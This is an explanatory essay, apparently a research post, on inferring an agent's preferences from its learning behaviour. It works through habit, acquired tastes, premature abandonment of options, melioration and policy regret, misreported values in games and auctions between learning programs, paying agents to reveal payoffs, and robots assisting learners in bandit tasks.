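In many computational models, an action becomes habitual because it has brought high rewards in the past. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returns to an older view, in which taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it. Its model reproduces the best-known signs of habit, in which an animal keeps performing an action after the outcome has lost its value or after the action has stopped making the outcome more likely. The model also explains why people and animals in experiments so often repeat their previous choices.

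These signs suggest a test in which the observer lets the child eat as many cupcakes as it likes just before a trial. A child who takes cupcakes because it wants them should then take fewer, while a child with a habit would carry on as before. However, the test only shows what controls the choice now. A child who carries on may have first taken cupcakes because it liked them, and formed the habit later.

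Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for habits in seven datasets from 594 people. Participants had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures, and were told after every press whether they were right. Someone who learns from outcomes should become less likely to repeat a mistake. With two or three pictures, people avoided the keys that had already failed. But in four of the five datasets with blocks of six pictures, people's mistakes in those blocks were no less likely to be ones they had made before. In two datasets, when people had many pictures to learn and made a mistake late on, they usually pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often for that picture.

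The best-fitting model has two parts. One is a working memory that learns quickly from outcomes but holds little and soon forgets. The other slowly strengthens the tendency to press whichever key the person pressed for a picture, whether it was right or wrong. The slow part alone performs no better than chance. But when Collins simulated both parts together in a choice between two options, the result looked like ordinary learning from payoffs, because the memory guided early choices towards the better option and the slow part then strengthened them.

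The direction of the trend is still evidence of what the person prefers, because the person's memory responds to outcomes and so the habit forms around the better option. But late choices are consistent partly because the person has made them before, so an observer who attributes all of that consistency to payoffs will overestimate how strongly the person prefers that option. Collins also found that a model combining memory, habit and value learning could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted less well, so the data don't rule out some learning of values.

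Collins's test needs at least two wrong answers. When a child chooses between a cupcake and a cricket, only one choice can be wrong, so the observer can't check whether the child prefers old mistakes to new ones. Adding a third option, such as an apple, would make the test possible.

Another approach is to compare early and late choices that have the same payoff. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 70 people played 320 rounds of a game. In each round, players had six seconds to make four moves across a grid, and they earned more the closer their points came to a target. The game highlighted a default sequence of moves and showed how many points it was worth, so players had little to learn about it. The targets were equally favourable to the default in both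 halves, so people who cared only about payoffs should have used it equally often in each. They used it in 53.3% of rounds in the first half and 55.2% in the second, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The researchers then fitted a model that multiplies the expected payoff of each sequence by a count of how often the player has used it. This is a Pólya urn with payoffs added. It predicted choices better overall than three models without the count, and was the best model for 27 of the 70 players. These 27 increased their use of the default from 46.2% to 51.6%, but this is not surprising, because the researchers had selected them for being best fitted by a model of repetition. Players also used the default much more often when it was one of the best sequences available, so they were still pursuing payoffs and not just acting out of habit.

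In this model, the strength of the habit depends on how many balls the urn starts with. Legler and colleagues found that this strength varied greatly from person to person. The difference matters to the observer because if the child's urn had started with 100 balls for each food instead of one, the probability of a split at least as extreme as 40 to 10 would have been about 0.01% instead of 43%.

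*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also reports evidence from fitted models that habits grow through repetition alone. People in that study became faster and more accurate at a sequence of actions as they learned it. So a child who reaches for the cupcake more quickly every week may be getting faster through practice, without liking cupcakes any more than before.

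### Changing tastes

A child can also come to like a food by eating it. If the first cupcake tastes sickly to the child and the fortieth tastes delicious, the child's choices may follow its preference throughout, even though that preference has changed. Delaney and colleagues point out that economic models usually assume people have stable preferences and already know them, while psychological models often have no stable preferences behind the choices. Their own experiment gave each imaginary fruit a fixed value for people to discover, whereas a child who acquires a taste can't discover it at first because it doesn't have it yet.

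The usual definition of regret is misleading in this case. If the cricket is always worth 0, the first cupcake is worth −0.5, and each cupcake the child eats makes the next one worth 0.05 more, up to a limit of 0.5, then the forty cupcakes in the child's record earn it 9.5 in total. Its regret is negative, because it ate most of its crickets while it still disliked cupcakes. But regret compares the child's choices with taking a cupcake every time at the payoffs cupcakes had on each trial of the record, and those payoffs depended on how many the child had already eaten. A child who took a cupcake every time would have acquired the taste sooner and earned 14.5. The record therefore looks better than always choosing either option, even though always choosing cupcakes would have earned the child 5 more.

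Which preference matters depends on what the observer wants to use it for. Someone ordering tomorrow's snack should go by the recent choices. Deciding whether to introduce a child to cupcakes at all is harder, because the child may dislike them now but feel differently after the introduction. Addiction is a more serious version of the same problem. Asking people beforehand isn't reliable either. Delaney and colleagues report that Loewenstein and Adler (1995) found that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes.

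To find out whether eating a food creates a liking for it, an observer can control how much of each food children eat before they choose. Half of a group could eat five crickets and fifteen cupcakes, and the other half the reverse. If the children already have fixed tastes, and five tries are enough to discover them, cupcakes should be about equally popular in both halves. If eating a food creates the liking, each half will tend to prefer the food it ate more of. The observer should wait a few days before offering the choice, so that the children are no longer tired of the food they ate most.

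### Stopping too early

A child whose first cricket is stale may never eat another, even if most crickets are good. This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses it to explore why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) explains that someone who wrongly believes an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief. People do correct a mistaken belief that an option is good, because they keep choosing it.

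Suppose that crickets are good 60% of the time and cupcakes only 50% of the time. A child who tries one cricket, and gives up crickets if it is bad, abandons the better food 40% of the time. A child who tries ten, and gives up crickets if fewer than half are good, makes the same mistake about 17% of the time. With fifty crickets, the child still makes it about 6% of the time.

An observer who assumes low regret can miss this mistake in a short record. A child who switches permanently to cupcakes after one bad cricket loses 0.1 per trial on average. Over the remaining 49 trials, the child's regret is about 5, which is below the square-root limit of 7.07. The limit would rule out this mistake only after about a hundred trials.

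Watching more children, which helped with the Pólya urn, can make this problem worse. Suppose that a cupcake is always worth 1, while a cricket is worth 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise. Crickets are worth twice as much on average, but 80% of children who judge them by a single taste will give them up. In about a third of groups of five, every child will do so. An observer who watched a hundred children would become very confident that cupcakes are better for them. The children would also seem to dislike risk, although they only judged crickets by too few tries.

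This bias can arise even if the agent never gives up an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep choosing an option that seems worse, but less often. They still gather less information about the options they underestimate than about the ones they overestimate.

Delaney and colleagues saw people's beliefs become biased in this way in their fruit experiment. People tended to try fruits they overestimated and learn the fruits' true value, but they often left alone fruits they underestimated, so over time their beliefs became too pessimistic on average. People with smaller budgets or fewer rounds were more likely to leave fruits untried. In a real market, an observer could therefore conclude that people aren't interested in a product when they can't afford to experiment with it.

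The best check is to get the agent to try the rejected option again. If a child who has refused crickets for weeks eats several more and then starts choosing them, it probably refused them because the first few happened to be bad. If it goes back to choosing cupcakes, that is better evidence of a preference than more weeks of refusals would be.

### Changing circumstances

The cupcakes may have changed. If the baker improved the recipe after trial 20, a child who already knew both foods and had liked them about equally might take 11 cupcakes in the first twenty trials and 29 in the next thirty, just like a child who was learning. The observer would be right to conclude that the child now prefers cupcakes. But the early choices of crickets would not have been mistakes, so an observer who counted them as mistakes to estimate how strong the preference is would get the wrong answer.

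A sudden jump in the record suggests a change in circumstances, but it isn't conclusive, because children may take a while to notice a new recipe, and someone who is learning may suddenly realise something. A better test is to start observing several children on different dates. Their choices should change at about the same date if the recipe is responsible, but after a similar number of trials if the children are learning.

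Other agents' behaviour can also change an agent's circumstances. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study programs that play games repeatedly on behalf of their users and learn to minimise regret. In one game, the first program chooses Top or Bottom and the second chooses Left or Right. The payoffs below are consistent with the results they give:

| | Left | Right |
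|---|---|---|
| Top | first gets 2, second gets −1 | first gets −1, second gets 1 |
| Bottom | first gets −1, second gets 3 | first gets 1, second gets −1 |

In the long run, the second program chooses Left 40% of the time. If the first program's user tells it that the outcome Top and Left is worth only 1, the second program chooses Left 50% of the time, although its own payoffs have not changed. The lower value makes Top a worse choice for the first program, which starts to play Bottom more often. Left then becomes the better choice for the second program. As the second program plays Left more often, Top becomes a better choice for the first program again, and the first program eventually returns to playing Top two thirds of the time, as in the original game.

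An observer who assumes that the second program's choices improve would conclude that Left had become worth more to it. The observer could correct this mistake by calculating regret, but not by checking how often the first program plays Top in the long run, because that frequency is the same before and after. When the first program plays Top two thirds of the time, Left and Right both earn the second program an average of 1/3 per round, so it has no regret whether it plays Left 40% or 50% of the time. The rise is therefore no evidence of a change in the second program's payoffs.

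Programs like these may also never reach stable behaviour. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated 50,000 rounds of the original game, and the second program played Left 40.5% of the time overall, close to the 40% that theory predicts. But both programs' behaviour kept changing throughout. Someone who saw only part of the simulation could easily mistake a temporary swing for a lasting trend.

### Misreported values

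The first user in this game gains by misreporting. Top and Left is worth 2 to that user, but telling the program that it is worth 1 raises the user's average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 per round, because the second program then plays Left more often. An observer who works out the payoffs from the programs' choices gets the reported value of 1 instead of the true value of 2.

The second user can misreport as well. In the Nash equilibrium between the two users, the first reports a payoff of 3 when it is really 2, and the second reports a payoff of 1/3 when it is really 3. Both earn what they would have earned if both had told the truth, but the misreporting makes the observer's estimate of the second payoff too low by a factor of nine.

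Firms can distort their apparent costs in the same way. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms use learning programs to decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. With honest reports, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 to its program, its output rises, its rival's output falls, and its profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms misreport, each ends up reporting a cost of 2/5, producing 1/5, and earning only 1/50.

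An observer who picks the cost with the least regret would infer 0.4 instead of the true 0.5, and would see no regret at that cost. These firms make their costs look lower than they are, and both lose by it, whereas the colluding sellers in the earlier pricing example made their costs look higher.

Bids can mislead an observer even in auctions that economists call truthful. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can gain by misreporting this value when learning programs bid for them. Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to another. If both report their values honestly, the first user's program always loses in the long run. If the first user reports 1 instead,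 the program learns to bid above 0.5 and always wins. The rival's program then loses the auction whatever it bids, so it doesn't learn to favor high bids over low ones. The average price is about 0.27, and the first user gains about 0.13 per auction.

At zero regret, the winning program's bids are consistent with any value of at least 0.5, which includes the false report of 1 but not the true value of 0.4. An observer who picks one of these values would always overestimate what the item is worth to this user. Allowing a little regret can bring the true value back into the set. If the rival's bids were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, an allowance of 0.01 per auction would be enough to include 0.4.

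In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for a large class of learning programs, if the bidding in such an auction settles into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins and pays about what the item is worth to the other user. Neither user can then gain much in the long run by misreporting their value to their program. So when learning programs do the bidding, a first-price auction may give an observer better evidence of users' values than a second-price auction, although the opposite is usually true when people bid for themselves.

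Payments outside an auction can completely hide how much the bidders value the item. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that users of learning programs have an incentive to make such payments in a second-price auction. In the paper, the user with the highest value can offer the others a tiny payment, after which their programs learn to bid zero and the winner gets the item at a price of zero. An observer who saw the losers' bids fall steadily to zero, but didn't know about the payments, might conclude that the losers had discovered that the item was worthless to them, when they may want it almost as much as the winner does.

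In all of these examples, users gain from misreporting only because another program reacts. When nothing else reacts, a user does best by giving their program the true payoffs. An observer who suspects misreporting should therefore look for a record of the same user's program in such a situation and check whether that record implies the same values.

The child can have a reason to hide what it wants, even though it makes its own choices and so has no program to mislead. If its parents demand chores in return for whichever snack it seems to love, it may keep eating an occasional cricket so that they demand fewer chores for cupcakes. The observer would count those choices as mistakes, and the better the child was at bargaining, the weaker its preference for cupcakes would appear.

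## From single choices to sequences, and how to check by intervening

A child can prefer each choice it learns to make without wanting their combined result. For example, an older child might have a classmate who always offers the same three trades. The child can swap an apple and 10p for a biscuit, a biscuit and 10p for a cupcake, and a cupcake and 10p for an apple. It refuses most trades at first, but after a few weeks it accepts nearly all of them. After every three trades, the child has an apple again but 30p less.

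An observer who studies each trade separately will infer that the child values a biscuit at least 10p more than an apple, a cupcake at least 10p more than a biscuit, and an apple at least 10p more than a cupcake. No fixed payoffs can satisfy all three, because the differences around a loop must add up to zero and these add up to at least 30p. The same trades could come from a child who enjoys swapping and considers 10p a fair price for it, or from one who looks only at the snack on offer and has never noticed where its money goes.

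The LessWrong commenter who proposed the online learning assumption saw this problem. They made the assumption because the agent isn't fully rational, so the observer can't also assume that the agent foresees a long chain of its own choices. An observer who knows what the child does at each step may be able to predict the whole chain better than the child can, but that is no evidence that the child wants it.

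### Options that pay now and cost later

In laboratory experiments, people often settle on the option that pays more now, even when choosing it lowers what they earn later. Psychologists call this melioration. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment from 1986 in which 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys. They had ten minutes to press as often as they could, but had to wait after every press. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. Nobody told the participants this, though they had 100 practice choices to find it out.

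The following waits would fit the reported earnings. If someone has been pressing only key 2, the next wait is 2 seconds if they press key 1 and 4 seconds if they press key 2. If they have been pressing only key 1, the next wait is 6 seconds for key 1 and 8 seconds for key 2. Each press of key 1 then saves 2 seconds now but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, or 4 seconds in all. In ten minutes, a person who always presses key 2 earns 3 dollars and a person who always presses key 1 earns 2 dollars.

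None of the 17 earned the maximum. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten. They had only ten minutes to discover a hidden rule and about a dollar at stake, so they might have done better with more practice.

Herrnstein and colleagues then ran six more procedures with students and other volunteers. People more often failed to maximise their earnings when the effect of a choice was spread over a longer run of later choices, and when a choice changed the speed of the payments rather than their size. Explicit instructions on how to earn the most helped only partly. Rats and pigeons in similar experiments typically lost between a quarter and a third of the food they could have had, although in one experiment pigeons ended up between melioration and the best strategy. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* cites many other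 studies that support the theory.

Melioration is itself a way of learning. In the usual formal version, the share of choices that go to option 1 changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = f(v_1 - v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are what each option currently earns per unit of time spent on it, and $f$ is an increasing function with $f(0) = 0$. So an observer who assumes that choices improve with experience will correctly infer which option currently pays more. The mistake is to conclude that the person is better off for choosing it again and again.

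Herrnstein and colleagues describe a workaholic whose long hours spoil their time with family and friends. Work then becomes more attractive by comparison, so the person works even more. This person's record would mislead an observer in the same way an addict's would. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, suggest that the same thing may happen with exercise, saving and lottery tickets, where people make many small choices and may reliably end up with a result that is poor by their own standards.

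### Regret and policy regret

Ordinary regret misses this kind of mistake, just as it did when eating cupcakes changed the child's tastes. Someone who always pressed key 1 appears to have chosen perfectly, because after that history pressing key 2 would have meant waiting 8 seconds instead of 6. Someone who always pressed key 2 appears to have wasted 2 seconds every time, because after that history pressing key 1 would have meant waiting 2 seconds instead of 4.

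Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this calculation compares the agent with someone in an impossible position. The world goes on reacting to the choices the agent really made, while the agent secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret, which compares the agent with what would have happened if it had chosen one option from the start and the world had reacted to that. If the payoff $u_t$ can depend on every choice up to trial $t$, policy regret is

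$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \dots, a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Ordinary regret has $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a)$ in the first sum instead. The two are equal when earlier choices don't affect later payoffs. For the two keys they give opposite verdicts:

| Person | Average wait | Ordinary regret per choice | Policy regret per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses key 1 | 6 seconds | 0 | 2 seconds |
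| Always presses key 2 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0 |

Policy regret also better explains the behavior of the two shops that kept their prices high for fifty days because each expected the other to retaliate. Each had an ordinary regret of 100. If one shop had always cut its price and the other had retaliated from the second day on, the first would have earned 54 in total instead of 150, so its policy regret is zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) even claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts to the agent.

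Policy regret is the better measure of how well the people with the two keys did, but theirs wasn't low. An observer who assumed it was low would have to explain why they kept pressing key 1, and would conclude that they liked key 1 for its own sake or didn't mind earning less.

Arora and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. If the first choice permanently determines all later payoffs, a learner that chooses wrongly can never recover. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because from then on every option is equally bad.

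A guarantee is possible if each result depends on only a limited number of past choices. The learner repeats each choice for a block of trials and judges it by the average result. In the experiment with the keys, someone who pressed each key thirty times in a row could have noticed that the last twenty waits were 4 seconds each for key 2 and 6 seconds each for key 1. Someone who switches every few presses can't see this difference. An observer can therefore check whether the agent has ever stayed with each option long enough to learn its later effects.

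With blocks of a suitable length, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ can achieve policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$, so its average policy regret falls slowly. For Exp3 with two options and an environment with a memory of ten choices, the main term of the bound on average policy regret stays above 1, the maximum possible loss per trial, until about 13,000 choices. Given the waits described above, the participants had time for 100 to 150 choices.

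### When the agent moves between situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use policy regret when an agent's actions affect which situation it faces next. They assume that the agent's results approach those of the best possible policy, so the agent must learn where its actions lead.

For a low-regret agent, their method predicts that in each situation the agent will do whatever it did the last time it was there. They state that the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most the number of situations plus the agent's own regret. They present this as following from the proof for a single situation, but it also seems to require that a wrong first guess has no lasting effect. For example, one door might lead to a room with snacks every day, and another to an empty room that locks behind whoever enters. A child who takes the door to the snacks on the first day has no regret. Someone who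 has to pick a door before seeing what the child does may be locked in the empty room for good, and would then lose more every day.

Even then, the observer learns only which action is best in each situation. To learn how good the other actions are, Abdel Sadek and colleagues again assume Boltzmann choice. The quantity they infer is the value of an action, meaning its payoff now plus the best payoffs it makes possible later. For a situation $s$ that the agent has visited $N(s)$ times, their proof bounds the error by

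$$\frac{2}{\kappa \beta}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (2SKT/\varepsilon)}{N(s)}} + \frac{f(N(s))}{\kappa\, N(s)}$$

where $S$ is the number of situations and the other symbols have the same meanings as for a single situation, with $\kappa$ and $f$ now applied to each situation separately. If an agent makes 9,900 of its 10,000 choices in the kitchen and 100 in the garden, the first term is about ten times as large for the garden.

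When Abdel Sadek and colleagues add up the errors, they multiply each by $\sqrt{N(s)/t}$, where $t$ is the number of choices so far. An error in the garden then counts about a tenth as much as one in the kitchen, and situations the agent never visits don't count at all. If the agent's own total error in each situation grows like the square root of the number of visits to it, the weighted total grows only slightly faster than $S\sqrt{T}$. They consider the weighting fair because the observer has seen less of the rare situations. It is a fair way to grade the observer, but the whole error matters to someone who has to act for the agent in a rare situation such as a fire.

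The assumption about learning is also stronger than it was for a child with two snacks. In the experiment with the keys, the situation is the last ten presses, so there are 1,024 possible situations. A person who always presses key 1 soon stays in one of them and never finds out what the others are like.

### Showing the agent where its behaviour leads

The observer can't deduce that the agent wants a whole sequence just because it wants each step, so the LessWrong commenter proposed some checks. The simplest is to wait and see whether the whole sequence becomes more common when the agent has a chance to start it.

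By itself, this check is too easy to pass. If the child's chance of accepting each of the three trades rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of completing the loop rises from about 13% to 73%, even if it never thinks beyond the next snack. A better test is to change what will be available later. A child who trades its apple to get a cupcake two steps later should make that trade less often on days when it knows the classmate has no cupcakes. If it accepts the first trade just as often on those days, it probably wants the biscuit.

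The commenter also suggested putting signposts in the agent's surroundings, such as pictures of the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th steps of the chain that the observer expects. If the agent then follows the chain more often, it probably wants what the later pictures show. The commenter thought that loops with a side effect would be especially informative. Someone who notices that a loop is earning them money may go round it more often, because they wanted the money, and may stop if they notice that it is draining their money. For the child, the observer could draw the apple, the biscuit, the cupcake and the apple again, with three coins missing.

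If the child stops trading after seeing the drawing, it probably hadn't wanted to spend 30p on getting its own apple back. If it continues, the observer learns less. Herrnstein and colleagues give two reasons for melioration: some people don't know about the later effects of their choices or can't work out what to do about them, while others know but find the immediate reward too tempting. Pointing out the later effects can help the first group but does little for the second. Some participants received explicit instructions and still didn't earn the maximum, which suggests that people can continue a loop after someone has pointed it out, even if they don't prefer the result.

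The child might also stop because it thinks an adult disapproves. The observer could test this by drawing a harmless loop as well, such as the child's walk to the kitchen and back. If the child gives up that walk too, it is reacting to the attention.

All of this requires the child to understand and believe the pictures. The commenter stressed that the observer and the agent must already be able to communicate, and that the observer must have watched the agent learn that the signs reliably predict the future. The observer could begin with two closed boxes, one with a cupcake inside and a picture of a cupcake on it. If a child who is known to prefer cupcakes comes to open the box with the picture in 19 trials out of 20, it has learned to use the pictures, since guessing would do that well only about once in 50,000 attempts. This doesn't show that it would believe a picture of something sixteen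 steps away, which it can't check so quickly. If the classmate also puts up misleading pictures, the child has good reason to doubt them all.

### Tears and smiles

Once the observer has learned from the child's changing choices what its tears and smiles mean, the observer can use them to learn about other foods in many fewer trials than it would need with choices alone. Suppose the child cried after 8 of its 10 crickets and after 4 of its 40 cupcakes. Crying is then eight times as likely after crickets, which the child learned to avoid, as after cupcakes. The observer now gives the child an apple for the first time, and considers it equally likely that the child will like apples as much as cupcakes or as little as crickets. If the child cries, the probability that it dislikes apples rises to 89%. If it cries over a second apple too, the probability is about 98%, provided that the two reactions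 are independent.

This calibration uses only two foods, which differ in many ways. The child may cry at anything crunchy, including apples that it would happily learn to choose. The observer should therefore calibrate the signal on several pairs of foods and check it on other pairs. The sample is also small, since tears in 8 of 10 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. The commenter's child is imaginary, so the story is an argument for the method, not evidence that tears and smiles work this way. One could collect such evidence from people who can't speak by noting which items make them smile and then testing which of those they will press a switch to get.

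A signal may stop working once someone acts on it. If the parents replace any food that makes the child cry with a better one, the child can learn to cry over cupcakes in the hope of ice cream. If it cries after 30 of 40 cupcakes and 8 of 10 crickets, the rates are 75% and 80%, too close for the observer to tell from crying which food the child prefers. The commenter expected this to happen once the observer and the agent know each other well, and compared it to lying about one's goals in a negotiation.

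The tears are still evidence at that point, but the observer should now treat them as a choice. Crying has gone from rare to common because of how the parents respond, so under the learning assumption the child prefers that response. To preserve what crying originally meant, the observer should calibrate it before anyone responds to it, and recalibrate it regularly against choices the child makes for itself. Crying that starts before the child has tasted the food, or stops when the parents leave the room, suggests that the meaning has changed.

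### Paying the agent

Watching a low-regret agent may never reveal how strong its preference is, but an observer who can pay the agent can find out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give a method that works for any low-regret agent with fixed payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the observer would use it on the child as follows:

1. Offer a payment of 1 for taking either food.
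2. After every trial, lower the payment for the food the child took and raise the payment for the other by the same amount, keeping both between 0 and 2.
3. At the end, average the payments offered for each food. The difference between the averages is the estimated payoff gap.

If a cupcake is worth 0.4 more to the child than a cricket, the average payments will be close to 0.8 for the cupcake and 1.2 for the cricket, which makes the two foods equally attractive. As long as one food is more attractive, a child who learns will take it more often, and the payment for that food will fall. To adjust the payments, the observer only needs to see the child's choices.

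Raising the payment for crickets until the child starts taking them can fail, because an agent that has so far done better than every fixed option by 20 could ignore a generous offer for the next 20 trials and still have no regret. Zhang and colleagues' method tolerates such delays because it averages over the whole record.

The following comparison with watching alone comes from working through their proof for two options, assuming that the child's total regret (including payments) stays below the square root of the number of trials. The watched child is the one who takes 10 crickets early on and then only cupcakes.

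| Trials | Range for the gap from watching | Margin of error from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.18 to 0.71 | 0.43 either way |
| 1,000 | −0.03 to 1 | 0.10 either way |

After fifty trials, paying is hardly better than watching. After a thousand, paying gives a fairly precise estimate, while watching still sets no upper limit on it. Halving the error takes about four times as many trials, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Even with payments, we can't distinguish a child who loves both foods from one who barely tolerates either, because only the difference in how much it likes them affects its choices.

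Precision requires large payments, averaging about 1 per trial, which is as much as the largest possible gap between the foods. Zhang and colleagues show that in some games the total cost has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

The method also extends to several agents playing a game together. The observer sends all but one agent an instruction, pays them well to follow it, and measures the remaining agent's payoffs. The observer must repeat this for every combination of the others' actions and for every agent. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible outcomes, so the method is practical only for small games.

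Payments can change the preference the observer is trying to measure. The child will eat far more crickets than it would without payments, and may come to like them. A child who understands how the payments work can also deceive the observer without losing anything. Suppose it acts as if it preferred crickets by 0.4. The payments will settle around 1.2 for cupcakes and 0.8 for crickets, so it gets 1.6 from every cupcake and 0.8 from every cricket. If it takes each food half the time, its average is 1.2, the same as if it had been honest. The method works because an agent with low ordinary regret doesn't look ahead in this way and takes the cupcake whenever that is the better offer, although the same failure to look ahead misleads an observer of sequences.

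The agent may well have a reason to deceive. Zhang and colleagues want to learn payoffs partly to steer agents, at the lowest cost, towards outcomes that the person paying prefers. An agent who knew this could gain by appearing harder to persuade.

### Helping an agent that is still learning

An observer can start helping before the agent has finished learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who asks for an option on every trial and a robot that decides which option the person gets. The robot sees only the requests, not the payoffs the person experiences.

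The robot can correct the person's mistake of giving up on an option too early. Suppose the person requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot can then serve the most requested option on most days and each of the others less and less often, but without ever stopping. The person keeps learning about every option, and the average regret of the two together shrinks to zero. A child whose first cricket was stale would get another chance to find out that crickets are usually good.

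A robot that serves the most requested option can make things worse. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot and a person who always asks for what has been best so far can get stuck on the wrong option forever. After one stale cricket, the child asks for cupcakes, the robot serves cupcakes, and the child learns nothing more about crickets. The robot treats each further request as more evidence that the child prefers cupcakes, although the child keeps asking for them partly because of what the robot serves.

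A person who learns badly can be easier to help than one who learns well. Some people might follow the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", in which they ask for the same option again if it was good last time and otherwise ask for a different one at random. On their own, they never stop making mistakes. But when every outcome is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each request whether the last outcome was good, so it can learn as well as if it had seen the payoffs itself.

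Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and fifty trials, using robots that they had trained on each kind of simulated person. The table gives the change in the total number of good outcomes compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot trained on this kind of person | Robot that assumes the person already knows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
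| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| At random, according to how likely each option is to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favouring options that might be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning did harm in four cases out of five. A robot trained on the wrong kind of learner often did harm too. For example, some simulated people chose the best option so far, apart from some random choices, and only the robot trained on such people helped them. The small loss with the nearly optimal rule came from imperfect training, since that robot could have avoided it by serving what the person asked for. Help worked best when the requests revealed a lot about which option was best. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, the correlation between the information in the first five requests and the regret after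 help was −0.82.

These simulations involved no real people, so they don't show whether a robot could help someone whose way of learning is unknown. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) adds realism by simulating people who avoid risk. In this version, the robot can see which kind of reward each option gives, and so how variable the option is, but has to infer how much the person values each kind. People who avoid risk also explore differently, and the paper doesn't resolve the errors this causes.

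When a robot helps by choosing the child's snacks, the observer's record of what the child ate mostly reflects the robot's decisions. The observer therefore has to record requests and servings separately, and interpret each request based on what the robot served before. If the child finds that its requests make no difference, it may also stop thinking about them, or ask for cupcakes out of habit because it always gets them.

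In another version of the simulation, the robot could either choose for the person or let the person choose, which was the only way it could see the person's choices. The trained robot first served all of the options so that the person could learn about them. It then watched the person choose for a while before it started choosing the option that the person seemed to like best.
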